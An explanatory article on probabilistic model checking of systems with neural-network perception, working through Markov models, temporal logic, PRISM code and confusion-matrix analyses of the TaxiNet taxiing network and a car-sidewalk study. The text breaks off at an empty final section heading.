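# Probabilistic models of neural networks in formal verification

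## Markov models, temporal logic and networks that err

Formal verification is a field of computer science that uses mathematical models to prove that systems meet precisely stated requirements. Engineers use it routinely to design integrated circuits and widely to find bugs in software. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual set-up, in which a verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. The verifier reports whether the property holds and, if it doesn't, typically gives a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property.

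Probabilistic model checking extends model checking to systems with random behaviour. The result is either a probability or a verdict on whether that probability stays within a given limit. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), the earliest work dates from the 1980s and concerned randomised algorithms, whose correctness had been hard to prove, especially when several processes ran at once. Later work covered communication protocols, airbags, pacemakers and spacecraft, and recent work has covered robots with unreliable sensors.

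A neural network fits badly into the older scheme because it is a function with thousands to billions of numerical weights, fitted to examples during training, and no part of it corresponds to a line of code with a known purpose. To verify a car that contains such a network, analysts therefore often replace the network with a probabilistic model of its outputs. They keep the ordinary models of the brakes, the controller and the car's motion, and compute the probability that the whole system meets its requirement.

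### Why fixed weights still leave room for chance

A trained image classifier with frozen weights normally computes the same label each time it receives the same picture. It is still described with probabilities because the model of the car contains no pictures. Each state of that model records only a few quantities, such as the distance to a crossing, the speed, and whether a pedestrian is there, so an enormous number of camera images can match the same state. Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, built simplified stand-ins for the vision of a lane-keeping car and of a farm robot, and had to evaluate how lighting, road surface and type of plant affected their precision. Scenes that look alike to a person can also give very different results. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification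 Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, mention changes in the angle of the sun as an example.

Let s be a state of the system, x an image and f(x) the network's output. Suppose that the images which occur in state s follow some distribution D(s). Then the probability of output y in state s is

Pr(y | s) = the probability that f(x) = y, when x comes from D(s).

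All the randomness comes from drawing the input x, and sensor noise enters through x too. Some networks add their own randomness. For example, a language model usually computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and then draws one at random, so the same input can lead to different outputs.

No one has an explicit description of D(s), and it changes with the place and the season. The same network weights can therefore have different error rates in different surroundings.

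Randomness of this sort differs from ignorance. If a detector misses one pedestrian in twenty under given conditions, the car's model can treat each miss as a random event with probability 0.05. Testers who have tried the detector on two hundred images can only estimate this probability. More images would improve their estimate but would not change how often the detector misses pedestrians under those conditions. Kwiatkowska and colleagues use the standard term epistemic uncertainty for such gaps in knowledge, which arise, for instance, when the modeller estimates probabilities from data. Interval Markov decision processes are among the models designed to represent this uncertainty, and they replace each probability with a range.

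A nondeterministic choice is one to which the model assigns no probability, so the analysis has to consider every option and report the worst or best result. According to *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, nondeterminism can represent an environment whose behaviour is unknown, the order in which parallel components act, parts of the system too complex to model efficiently, or the options open to a controller.

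Models of systems that contain neural networks commonly use probabilities where these can be measured, and nondeterminism for the rest. One could instead treat the network as too complex to model and allow it to output anything at any time. A proof under that assumption would be very strong, but usually none exists. For example, if a car's camera may report an empty road forever, the model will include collisions however good the brakes are. Seshia and colleagues make a similar point about the environment, arguing that purely nondeterministic models of traffic are likely to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice.

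### Markov chains and Markov decision processes

A Markov chain consists of a set of states, an initial state, and for each pair of states s and s′ a probability P(s, s′) that the next state is s′ when the present one is s. For every s, these probabilities add up to 1. Labels such as *crash* mark the states in which some basic fact holds. The probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. In a three-state example from Forejt and colleagues, a path with steps of probability 1, 0.3 and 0.5 has probability 0.15.

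In a Markov model, the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. The modeller decides what a state contains, so a state can include relevant history. For example, if a car that has already failed to detect a pedestrian once is in a worse position than one that has not, the modeller can split the state "approaching" into "on time" and "late" and give each its own probabilities, though this makes the model larger.

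A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds choices. Each state has one or more available actions, and each action has its own probability distribution over next states. The rule for choosing actions is called a policy (also an "adversary", "strategy" or "scheduler"). It may depend on the whole history, and it may be random. An MDP has no probabilities for its runs until a policy is fixed, because nothing determines how often each action occurs. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain.

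A policy can represent different things depending on the actions it chooses among. If the actions are a robot's, the best policy is a plan for the robot, and if they are things that weather or traffic may do, the worst policy is a worst case to guard against. In both uses the policy has access to the true state. A controller that must rely on a neural network's outputs lacks that access, so its model is a partially observable MDP.

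### Two logics for requirements

Temporal logics are formal languages for statements about how things unfold over time. Linear temporal logic, LTL, concerns a single run of the system. It takes basic facts such as *crash* or *pedestrian*, combines them with "and", "or" and "not", and adds a few operators: G for "at every moment from now on", F for "at some moment", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". The requirement that the car never crashes becomes

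G ¬crash.

Badithela and colleagues need a slightly richer formula for a car that drives past a sidewalk. The car should not stop in front of an empty sidewalk, so one of their requirements amounts to G (*pedestrian* ∨ ¬*stopped*), where *stopped* means that the car is standing still on the last stretch of road before the sidewalk. This means that at every moment, either there is a pedestrian or the car is not standing there.

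An LTL formula is true or false for each run of a Markov chain, and a model checker computes the total probability of the runs that satisfy it.

In probabilistic computation tree logic, PCTL, the probability is part of the formula, and the formula is true or false of a state. The requirement that the probability of ever crashing be at most one per cent is

P≤0.01 [ F crash ].

Such formulas can be nested. The formula P≥1 [ G ( *late* → P≤0.2 [ F crash ] ) ] holds if, with probability 1, the chance of an eventual crash is at most 0.2 from every late state the car reaches. F can also have a deadline, so F≤10 means "within ten steps". For an MDP, the standard reading is that a state satisfies the bound only if the bound holds under every policy. A designer looking for a good controller instead asks whether some policy meets it.

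### From single steps to a probability of failure

Most safety questions come down to reachability, the probability of ever entering a set of bad states. Let x(s) be this probability from state s. If s is itself bad, x(s) = 1. If no path leads from s to a bad state, x(s) = 0. In every other case the chain must first take one step. It moves to s′ with probability P(s, s′), and since the future depends only on the present state, the probability of failure from there is simply x(s′), however the chain arrived. Adding up over all possible next states gives

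x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′).

A state's failure probability is the weighted sum of its successors' failure probabilities. This gives one equation per state, and a computer solves them together. States that cannot reach failure must first be set to zero, because a harmless state that loops to itself forever would otherwise yield only the equation x = x, which any number satisfies. Model checkers find these states beforehand by searching the graph, which requires knowing only which transitions are possible.

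Take a car that approaches a crossing with a pedestrian on it. With probability 0.05 the network errs and the car is late in braking. When the car is late, the network errs with probability 0.2 and the car crashes. In all other cases it stops safely. So

x(late) = 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 0 = 0.2

x(approaching) = 0.05 · 0.2 + 0.95 · 0 = 0.01.

The probability of failure is one in a hundred, and the state "approaching" just satisfies the PCTL formula P≤0.01 [ F crash ].

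Now suppose that the road may be wet, that a wet road raises the 0.2 to 0.5, and that the analyst has no idea how often this happens. The late state gets two actions, *dry* and *wet*, and the chain becomes an MDP. Instead of one failure probability there are two extremes, the smallest and the largest that any policy can bring about. The equations are as before except for a minimum or a maximum over the available actions a:

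x(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′),

and likewise with "min". For the crossing, the maximum is x(late) = max(0.2, 0.5) = 0.5, and x(approaching) = 0.05 · 0.5 = 0.025. The minimum stays at 0.01. The requirement now fails, since one policy breaks the bound.

If weather records showed that the road is wet one time in ten, independently of the network's errors, the analyst could treat the wet road as ordinary randomness. The crash probability when late would be 0.9 · 0.2 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.23, and the total crash probability would be 0.0115. The figure of 0.025 is higher because it leaves the weather unmodelled, but it holds as an upper bound for any mixture of wet and dry roads.

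A maximum of this kind can be too pessimistic because the policy may choose again in every state. Suppose a wet road also makes the car approach more slowly, so that the network's first error falls from 0.05 to 0.03. A road that is wet throughout then gives 0.03 · 0.5 = 0.015, and a dry one gives 0.01. If both states offer the choice, the maximum is still 0.025, from a road that is dry during the approach and wet an instant later. Such an abstraction is conservative, since it never makes the system look safer than it is, but it can lead an engineer to reject a sound design because of an impossible road. The remedy is to make the choice once, at the start, and store it in the state.

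For reachability, there is always an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state, without memory or randomization, as Forejt and colleagues note. Only finitely many such policies exist, so the minimum and maximum probabilities can be computed. Linear programming can give exact answers but does not scale to large models. Value iteration is more common. It starts with probability 1 for the bad states and 0 for all others, then applies the equations repeatedly. After n rounds it has the minimum or maximum probability of reaching a bad state within n steps, which approaches the true value as n grows.

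Value iteration approaches the true probability from below, so it can underestimate a probability of failure. Programs commonly stop when a round changes no value by more than a small threshold, but this does not ensure that the result is within that threshold of the true value. Forejt and colleagues give the example of a small Markov decision process whose maximum probability of success is exactly 0.75. With a threshold of 0.001, the iteration stopped after 23 rounds at 0.74849, an error of 0.00151. An error of this size would matter a good deal if the requirement allowed a failure probability of one in a million. Later methods compute both lower and upper bounds on the answer. The model checker PRISM added one of these methods, interval iteration, in version 4.4 in 2017, according to its news page.

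### PRISM and Storm

PRISM and Storm are the two general-purpose probabilistic model checkers that recur most in work on neural networks. PRISM had its first official release in 2001. Its manual describes the method as exhaustive search combined with numerical solution, and lists Markov chains, MDPs and their partially observable variants among the models, and PCTL, LTL and a logic that contains both, PCTL*, among the languages for properties. In the notation that PRISM accepts, the crossing with its uncertain road takes a few lines:

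```
mdp
module crossing
  s : [0..3] init 0;  // 0 approaching, 1 late, 2 crashed, 3 safe
  []    s=0  -> 0.05:(s'=1) + 0.95:(s'=3);
  [dry] s=1  -> 0.2:(s'=2) + 0.8:(s'=3);
  [wet] s=1  -> 0.5:(s'=2) + 0.5:(s'=3);
  []    s>=2 -> (s'=s);
endmodule
```

Each command has a condition on the left and the possible new values, with their probabilities, on the right. The model is nondeterministic because two commands apply when s is 1. The query `Pmax=? [ F s=2 ]` returns the largest probability of ever reaching the crash, here 0.025, and `Pmin=?` returns the smallest, 0.01.

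Storm does the same kind of work. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) presents its strengths as speed and a close link to Python. Storm builds the full table of states and transitions from a short description, solves the equations, and can then return the policy that attains the extreme value. This policy is often the most useful result for an engineer. In the crossing example, it would show that the wet road is the cause.

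The size of the state table also limits these models. Volk and colleagues model a children's board game in which players pick fruit before a raven arrives. A reduced version with two kinds of fruit and two pieces of each has 90 states, and the full game has around 22,500. Much larger models can be solved. Forejt and colleagues report that value iteration solved a network protocol model with about 1.9 million states in 17 seconds, although a model of a consensus algorithm with only 166,000 states took over six minutes because the values converged slowly. Compact encodings can handle even larger models if their structure is regular, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with more than ten billion states. The number of possible camera images is far larger still. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take 256 to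 the power of 1,800,000 different values.

### Requirements for the car, not for the camera

Pixels pose a second problem besides size. Even a checker of unlimited speed would need a requirement to check, and the natural one, "the network sees correctly", has no formal version. It would have to say that for every image x, if x shows a pedestrian, then f(x) = *pedestrian*. Writing the condition "x shows a pedestrian" would take a formula over 1.8 million numbers that is true of exactly those images in which a person appears, and anyone who had this formula could use it as the detector instead of the network. Some properties of networks do have a formal version, for instance that small changes to a given image leave its label unchanged, but a network can satisfy this one and still give the image and its slightly changed versions the same wrong label.

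Seshia and colleagues think a formal specification of the learned component may be unnecessary, and that one should instead specify the end-to-end behaviour of the system that contains it. Their example is a vehicle that must keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. This requirement concerns positions in the world and would apply equally to a car without a neural network. They also think a rough specification, inferred from the component's behaviour, could suffice for testing the component.

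Badithela and colleagues also argue, following earlier work by Dreossi and others, that misclassifications differ in their consequences. In their model, the car slows down when the network reports an object on the sidewalk and speeds up when it reports nothing. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for some other object, the car is still moving slowly enough to stop later. Mistaking her for an empty sidewalk is much worse, because the car speeds up. Each mistake counts as one error in an accuracy score, but a requirement on the whole car distinguishes them because they lead to different states.

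Describing the world remains difficult even with a system-level requirement. "Keep a minimum distance" is easy to write, but specifying what the other objects may do is quite hard. Seshia and colleagues think that for rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to define all the variables a model would have to contain. Any proof also needs figures for the network's errors. They ask that a learned component's uncertainty about its output be passed on to the rest of the system and represented in the overall model. In the crossing example, this uncertainty consists of the numbers 0.05 and 0.2, and the result of 0.01 is only as reliable as the measurements behind those numbers.

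## Replacing a perception network by its measured error rates

The error probabilities 0.05 and 0.2 in the crossing example were invented. For a real network someone has to measure them, and developers already do something close to this when they test a classifier. They run it on images whose true class they know and make a table, called a confusion matrix, of how often each true class receives each label. Badithela and colleagues gave an algorithm that turns such a matrix into a Markov chain, and tried it on their car and sidewalk example with small illustrative matrices. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did the same for a network from the aircraft industry in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). The paper includes their tables and PRISM code, so a reader can redo part of the analysis by hand.

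The network, TaxiNet, belongs to an experimental Boeing system that keeps a plane on the centre line of a taxiway. It receives a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, passes it through 24 layers, and outputs two numbers, the cross-track error and the heading error. The cross-track error is the plane's distance in metres from the centre line, and the heading error is the angle in degrees between the plane's direction and that line. A controller uses these numbers to steer the plane, and the camera then takes the next picture. The system is a closed loop because each output of the network affects the next picture.

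Boeing supplied two requirements for the whole system, defined by the plane's position and heading rather than by images. The plane must never be more than 8 metres from the centre line, because it would then have left the taxiway, or point more than 35 degrees away from the line, because it would then be hard to manoeuvre.

### One table for camera and network together

A state s of the model consists of the plane's true position and heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues treat the camera and the network as a single unit to avoid describing D(s), the distribution of images in each state. This unit gives the rest of the system an estimate y of the state, so the model needs only the probabilities Pr(y | s) from the previous section, which they write as α(s, y).

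To estimate them, the analyst collects test images from state s, runs the network on them and counts. If C(s, y) is the number of images from state s for which the network outputs y, then

α(s, y) = C(s, y) / (the total number of test images from state s).

Each row of the confusion matrix corresponds to one true state, and dividing a row by its total makes its entries sum to 1. The analyst must be able to run the network but doesn't need to look inside it or model the camera.

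The table α then has to be joined to the controller and to the plane's motion. Suppose that the controller responds to the estimate y with the action g(y), and that action a takes the plane from state s to the state move(s, a). Then the chain's transition probabilities are

P(s, s′) = Σ α(s, y), summed over all y for which move(s, g(y)) = s′.

Watson, Alur and colleagues write the construction in this general form in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. The formula sums over estimates because different estimates can lead the controller to the same action. It contains both s and y because the controller chooses an action to suit the estimate y, but the plane carries it out from s, which is how a wrong estimate does damage. In the TaxiNet model, the controller and the motion are deterministic and every estimate has a probability, so no nondeterminism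 remains and the result is a Markov chain rather than an MDP.

The size of the table depends on how many classes the network can output, not on how many weights it has. A table for K classes has K² entries, and each of its K rows needs enough test images of its own. The TaxiNet study has one table for five position classes and another for three heading classes, so 25 + 9 = 34 numbers replace a 24-layer network whose input consists of 216,000 pixel values. A network with a thousand times as many weights would also be replaced by 34 numbers if its outputs fell into the same classes.

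TaxiNet outputs two numbers rather than classes, so Păsăreanu and colleagues divided each number into ranges. The position ranges are a central band within 1.6 metres of the line and, on each side, a near band (1.6 to 4.8 metres) and a far band (4.8 to 8 metres). A heading within about 11.7 degrees of the line counts as straight, and anything beyond that as left or right.

### What the test images showed

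Boeing provided 11,108 labelled images, which the authors treat as representative. For heading, the counts and the resulting probabilities are as follows.

| True heading | Output: straight | Output: left | Output: right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) | 1,972 |

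The network classifies the heading correctly for 69.99% of the images and the position for 62.39%, but its accuracy differs greatly between rows. It labels a plane heading left correctly 96% of the time, and one heading right only 52% of the time. Păsăreanu and colleagues think the position of the camera may explain this difference. The totals also depend on the mix of test images, 63% of which show a plane heading straight. The Markov chain uses each row separately, so this mix affects how precisely the analyst can estimate each row's probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves.

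For position, the network is most accurate in the central band, where it labels 84.2% of images correctly, probably because its training data came mostly from runs along the centre line. It does much worse near the edges. In the far left band, where the plane is within about three metres of leaving the taxiway, it labels 25.4% of the 398 images correctly and 38.2% as "centre", so the controller receives "centre" more often than the correct label.

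The last row of the table contains 211 images of a plane heading right that the network labelled as heading left, and the result of the calculation below depends largely on these errors. The paper says that the network makes no "blatant" errors, in which it takes a plane on the left of the line for one on the right or the reverse. That is nearly true for position, with eight such images among the 11,108, but not for heading.

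### Two queries and a time limit

In the PRISM model, each control step runs through a fixed sequence. The model first draws an estimated position from the row for the true position, then an estimated heading from the row for the true heading. The controller picks one of three actions (go straight, turn left, turn right), and finally the plane moves. If the plane breaks one of the limits, the variable for position (`cte`) or heading (`he`) takes the special value −1. The two requirements become the queries

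P=? [ F cte = −1 ]

P=? [ F he = −1 ],

which ask for the probability of ever leaving the taxiway and of ever turning too far.

From every state in this chain, the plane has some probability of breaking a limit within a few steps, so a plane that taxied forever would break one limit or the other with probability 1. The model therefore contains a counter that stops the run at a chosen horizon N. The paper justifies short horizons by noting that a separate planning layer sets waypoints along the taxiway, and the system analysed here only steers the plane from one waypoint to the next.

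PRISM answered the first query for N = 30 in less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop. N = 30 means 29 movements, because the counter starts at 1 and the plane moves only while it is below N. This speed is expected because the chain has only a few plane states and some bookkeeping. Attaching confidence intervals to the answers took far longer, and the authors could not go beyond N = 4 within two hours.

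### Two control steps by hand

The analysis starts with a plane that is in the central band and heading straight. With perfect perception it would stay there forever, because the controller would always choose to go straight and the modelled plane doesn't drift, so any risk comes from the errors recorded in the two confusion matrices.

The controller follows a small table. It makes no distinction between the near and far bands on the same side.

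| Estimated position | Estimated heading: straight | Estimated heading: left | Estimated heading: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | go straight | turn right | turn left |
| Left of centre | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| Right of centre | turn left | go straight | turn left |

When the true position is the centre, the network outputs "centre" with probability 0.842, "left" with 0.010 and "right" with 0.148. The heading probabilities are those in the first row of the heading matrix. The model multiplies the two, as if errors in position and heading were independent. Adding up the combinations that lead to each action gives

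Pr(go straight) = 0.842 · 0.675 + 0.010 · 0.021 + 0.148 · 0.304 = 0.614

Pr(turn left) = 0.842 · 0.021 + 0.148 · (0.675 + 0.021) = 0.121

Pr(turn right) = 0.842 · 0.304 + 0.010 · (0.675 + 0.304) = 0.266.

So in almost two steps out of five, the controller turns a plane that needed no correction. The second term of the first line covers the case where the network gets both position and heading wrong, but the errors cancel and the controller still acts correctly.

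A single wrong turn doesn't take the plane past the heading limit or the position limit. In the model, a right turn from the starting state puts the plane in the near band on the right, heading right, and a left turn puts it in the near band on the left, heading left. The plane exceeds the heading limit if it then turns further in the same direction. It can't exceed the position limit within two steps, because it crosses at most one band per step.

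Consider first the plane that has turned right. Its true position is now the near right band, for which the network outputs "centre" with probability 0.339 and "left" with 0.001. Its true heading is right, and the last row of the heading matrix applies. A second right turn follows if the network outputs "centre" and "heading left", or if it outputs "left of centre" together with either "straight" or "heading left". The probability is

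0.339 · 0.107 + 0.001 · (0.377 + 0.107) = 0.0368.

For the plane that has turned left, a second left turn would require either the label "heading right", which the network gave to none of the 2,101 images of this kind, or the label "right of centre" together with "straight". This has probability 0.001 · 0.043, or about 0.00004. A plane that went straight in the first step is still centred and straight, and can't break the limit in the second. The chance of breaking the heading limit within two steps is therefore

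0.266 · 0.0368 + 0.121 · 0.00004 ≈ 0.0098,

or about one in a hundred. In the PRISM model this corresponds to N = 3.

Nearly all of it comes from one course of events. The plane is centred and straight, the network gets the position right but labels the heading as left, and the controller turns right to compensate. The plane now points right, and the network again labels its heading as left. It also labels the position as central, so the controller turns right once more. The probability of this sequence is

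(0.842 · 0.304) · (0.339 · 0.107) = 0.0093,

which is 95% of the total. Had the network noticed in the second step that the plane was right of the centre line, the controller would have gone straight and the heading limit would have held.

The most instructive of the four factors is 0.107, the share of images of a right-heading plane that the network labelled "left" (211 images). If retraining corrected half of these errors, the network's overall accuracy for heading would rise by less than one percentage point, to 70.9%, but the two-step risk would fall by almost half. The network labelled another 744 images of a right-heading plane "straight". These errors are more than three times as common but add almost nothing to the two-step risk, because the label "straight" leads to a second right turn only if the network also places the plane on the wrong side of the line. Boeing decided to retrain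 the network after seeing the confusion matrices, according to Păsăreanu and colleagues, who add that the company was more interested in the trends than in the exact probabilities.

### A guard that rejects suspicious images

The study includes a second version of the system with a run-time guard, which checks neuron values as the network processes each image and rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. The authors extracted the rules for this check from TaxiNet, using a method from their earlier work. Each rule consists of conditions on the values of individual neurons in the last layers before the output. One of the printed examples combines eight inequalities on seven neurons. When all eight hold, the rule predicts that the position estimate is off by more than 1 metre or the heading estimate by more than 5 degrees. The check adds very little time because the network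 computes these neuron values anyway, but unlike the confusion matrix, it requires access to the inside of the network.

If an image fails the check, the system takes another one. After M failures in a row, it hands control to a fail-safe mechanism, such as the pilot.

Of the 11,108 test images, 9,125 (82.1%) pass the guard. Among these, accuracy rises to 65.78% for position and 76% for heading. The counts imply that the network got the heading right for 840 of the 1,983 rejected images, or 42%. The guard therefore picks out bad cases, but it also discards many correct answers. These false alarms do little harm, since the system just takes another picture.

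The guard changes the Markov chain in two ways. First, a random step now precedes each estimate. It passes with probability 0.821 and fails with probability 0.179, and a counter i increases by one at each failure and returns to zero at each pass. Second, the estimates come from new confusion matrices, computed from only the 9,125 accepted images. A third query computes the probability that the counter reaches M, which makes the system abort.

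With the new matrices, the hand calculation gives a probability of 0.237 for a wrong right turn in the first step, down from 0.266. The probability of a second right turn falls by about half, from 0.0368 to 0.0181, mainly because the guard rejects 135 of the 211 images behind the entry 0.107, which lowers that entry to 0.048. The probability of breaking the heading limit in two steps therefore falls from 0.0098 to about 0.0043, if the system doesn't abort first.

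The probability of aborting depends strongly on M. At each control step it is 0.179³ = 0.0057, or about one in 174, with M = 3, and about one in 5,400 with M = 5. Păsăreanu and colleagues report a very small probability of aborting, but this part of the model is rather optimistic because it treats each new image as an independent draw. An image taken a moment later from the same place in the same light will look much like the one that just failed, and may well fail too.

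The figure of 0.821 is also an average. According to the published counts, 95% of images of a left-heading plane pass the check, but only 79% of images of a plane going straight do. The paper notes that giving each state its own passing probability would make the model more exact with little extra effort.

### What has to be true for the figures to hold

A probability such as 0.0098 describes the Markov chain. It applies to the aircraft only under several assumptions, some stated explicitly and others made to keep the model small.

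They assume that, for each state, the test images are drawn independently from the distribution that the plane will meet in operation. Images from a video of one taxiing run would not satisfy this, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so 2,000 frames might contain little more information than a few dozen well-separated pictures.

Even with independent images, the counts only approximate the true error rates. The published version of the study calls α a conservative abstraction that maps each state to every possible estimate, but the zero in the heading matrix makes the chain treat an estimate as impossible just because it never occurred in the test. If the network actually labelled one in a thousand left-heading planes as heading right, about one in eight test sets of this size would contain no such error. That error rate would add less than 1% to the risk in the two-step calculation,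 so the zero matters little there. It would matter more to someone trying to show that a particular failure is impossible, and the study suggests formal proofs about the network for that.

The assumption that position and heading errors are independent has a larger effect. Under this assumption, the probability that both errors occur together is 0.339 · 0.107 = 0.036. But a single bad image, such as one with glare, could easily cause both. Given only the two row probabilities, the joint probability could be anything from 0 to 0.107. At the upper end, the two-step risk would be about 0.028, nearly three times the calculated value. The paper assumes independence to simplify the chain and mentions the remedy of measuring one confusion matrix for position and heading together. With 15 joint states, that matrix would have 225 entries instead of 34, all estimated from the same 11,108 images.

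The chain also assumes that, given the plane's state, each estimate is independent of the previous one. Yet 95% of the risk comes from a sequence in which the network gives the same wrong label, "heading left", twice in a row. If whatever misled the network in the first step is still in view in the second, this repetition is more likely than the table indicates.

Dividing the outputs into classes can make a small error count as a mistake and a large one count as correct. TaxiNet's average error is 1.185 metres in position and 7.86 degrees in heading, about a third of the width of a band in each case. The confusion matrix records an error if the plane is 1.5 metres from the line and the network outputs 1.7, but a success if the plane is 1.6 metres to the left and the network outputs 1.6 metres to the right. Each row also averages over all positions within a band, in the proportions found in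 the test images, so a plane that in operation spends most of its time near the edge of the central band would have different error rates. The model of the plane's motion is just as coarse, since every turn from the centre takes the plane into the next band and the next heading class. Planned work includes using finer partitions and checking the models against simulations.

Finally, the distribution of images must stay the same over time. Păsăreanu and colleagues regard a probabilistic analysis as "average-case" rather than "worst-case", and for TaxiNet the average can hide large differences. Watson and colleagues found that the network's accuracy for heading was 91.25% on a set of bright images and 53.87% on a set of dark ones. A matrix that pools the two sets doesn't give the right error rates for either. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*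 (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) states that no one had yet investigated perception models of this kind under a change in the visual distribution. It proposes using data from the new surroundings to measure how probable it is that the old model still applies.

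## How a component's error rate becomes a system's failure probability

Errors that count equally towards a network's accuracy can add very different amounts of risk, as with TaxiNet's wrong heading labels. Accuracy alone therefore cannot determine how safe the whole system is. This is true even in a model with a single decision.

Suppose that a drone is looking for its landing pad. On each pass over the field, the network finds the pad with probability p and the drone lands safely. With probability q the network reports a pad where there is a pond, and the drone is lost. Otherwise it reports nothing and the drone flies another pass. After a fruitless pass the situation is the same as before it, so the probability x of losing the drone satisfies

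x = q + (1 − p − q) · x, which gives x = q / (p + q).

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.01, the probability of loss is 0.011. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.001, it is 0.0017. The less accurate network's probability of loss is less than a sixth of the other's, because most of its failures lead only to another pass.

This ranking also depends on the drone's battery life. Suppose the battery lasts for five passes and the drone is lost when it runs out. The less accurate network finds nothing in all five passes with probability 0.399⁵ = 0.010, which brings its total failure probability to 0.0118, compared with 0.0110 for the more accurate network. With a sixth pass, the less accurate network's total falls to 0.0057, and it is the safer network again.

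The drone's loop comes to an end, but many systems face a new risk at every step for as long as they run. If each step independently leads to failure with probability ε, the probability of failure within N steps is

1 − (1 − ε)^N.

If a component has an independent error probability of ε = 0.0001 at each step, the probability of at least one error in 10,000 steps is 0.63. A controller that acts ten times a second takes that many steps in under 17 minutes. To keep the total probability at 0.01 over the same period, ε would have to be about one in a million. A failure probability therefore means little without a stated time period.

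### One confusion matrix in different cars

The car and sidewalk study by Badithela and colleagues shows how much the rest of the system matters. The road has 65 cells, the sidewalk lies beside cell 57, and the car can change its speed by at most one cell per step. On the sidewalk there is a pedestrian, some other object or nothing, and this doesn't change during a run. With c for the car's cell and v for its speed, the three requirements are

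φ1 = G ( *ped* ∨ ¬(c = 56 ∧ v = 0) )

φ2 = G ( *ped* → (c < 56 ∨ (c = 56 ∧ v = 0)) )

φ3 = G ¬( c < 56 ∧ v = 0 ).

The car must not stop at cell 56 without a pedestrian, must stop there if there is one, and must never stop earlier.

The algorithm builds a separate Markov chain for each of the three things that may be on the sidewalk. It obtains the transition probabilities by the same sum over labels as in the TaxiNet model. Storm then computes the probability that the chain satisfies the formulas. The main matrix in the study is invented:

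| True class | Output: pedestrian | Output: object | Output: empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Empty | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

Consider a car that starts at speed 10 with a pedestrian ahead. It covers 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells while braking, so it can stop at cell 56 only if it slows down at every step. In the first nine steps the label "object" is as good as "pedestrian", because the controller slows down for both. In the last step, from speed 1 to a standstill, only "pedestrian" will do. The probability of stopping correctly is

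(12/15)⁹ · 10/15 = 0.089.

The paper gives this product as 0.895, but the product can't exceed its last factor, 0.667. A car that never exceeds speed 1 needs only that last label to be correct, so it stops with probability 0.667. The same confusion matrix is therefore compatible with a car that usually stops and with one that usually doesn't.

The probability of stopping for a pedestrian generally falls as the initial speed rises. A slow car receives more labels on the way, and one wrong label changes its speed by only one unit, so it has time to recover. However, when the top speed is 10, the probability rises slightly between initial speeds 9 and 10, because a car that has to brake at every step benefits even from the wrong label "object". For a car that starts at speed 1, the probability is the same for every top speed of 3 or more, because the car would need several "empty" labels in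 a row to become dangerously fast.

Badithela and colleagues also varied the network's precision and recall for pedestrians. Precision is the share of "pedestrian" reports that are correct, and recall is the share of pedestrians that the network reports. Developers can usually raise one only by lowering the other, and they tend to favour recall for safety. In the study's construction, a car with top speed 1, a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.7 stops for 99% of pedestrians, but also in 21% of the cases where there is none. With a recall of 0.7 and a precision of 0.99, it stops needlessly in only 0.35% of cases but drives past 30% of pedestrians. Maximising recall lowers the probability of satisfying φ1, and maximising precision lowers it for φ2, so neither can satisfy all the requirements. The acceptable compromise depends on the probability that the designer demands for each formula.

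### Tables that fit the controller

A single matrix also does not distinguish a pedestrian at 5 metres from one at 80 metres. *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) therefore uses a separate matrix for every 10 metres of distance, up to 100 metres. The Markov chain uses the matrix for the car's current distance from the crossing.

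They also changed what the matrix counts. An ordinary matrix counts objects, so a group of five pedestrians gives the detector five chances to err, even though the car will stop if the detector reports any one of them. Their matrix counts images, and its classes are statements that matter to the controller, such as "there is a pedestrian in this range" or "there is a pedestrian and an obstacle".

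The data came from running the detector YOLOv3 on front-camera images from 85 scenes of the driving dataset nuScenes. Within 10 metres, the detector found 31 of 152 pedestrians (20%). When the count was of statements about an image instead of individual objects, it reported a pedestrian in 22 of the 81 images (27%) that showed pedestrians and no obstacles. The car met its requirements with a probability of only about 0.2 at a top speed of 1. At low speeds, separating the matrices by distance roughly doubled the probability, and counting statements instead of objects also raised it.

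We can't infer much about modern cars from these low figures, because the detector had been trained on another dataset, used a single camera and didn't track objects from one image to the next. With randomly generated matrices, the probability came close to 1 only when the detector found more than 99% of pedestrians. The finer tables need more data. Two kinds of object already give four classes, so there are 16 entries for each of ten distances, and only 20 images showed both a pedestrian and an obstacle within 10 metres.

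### The failure probability as a formula

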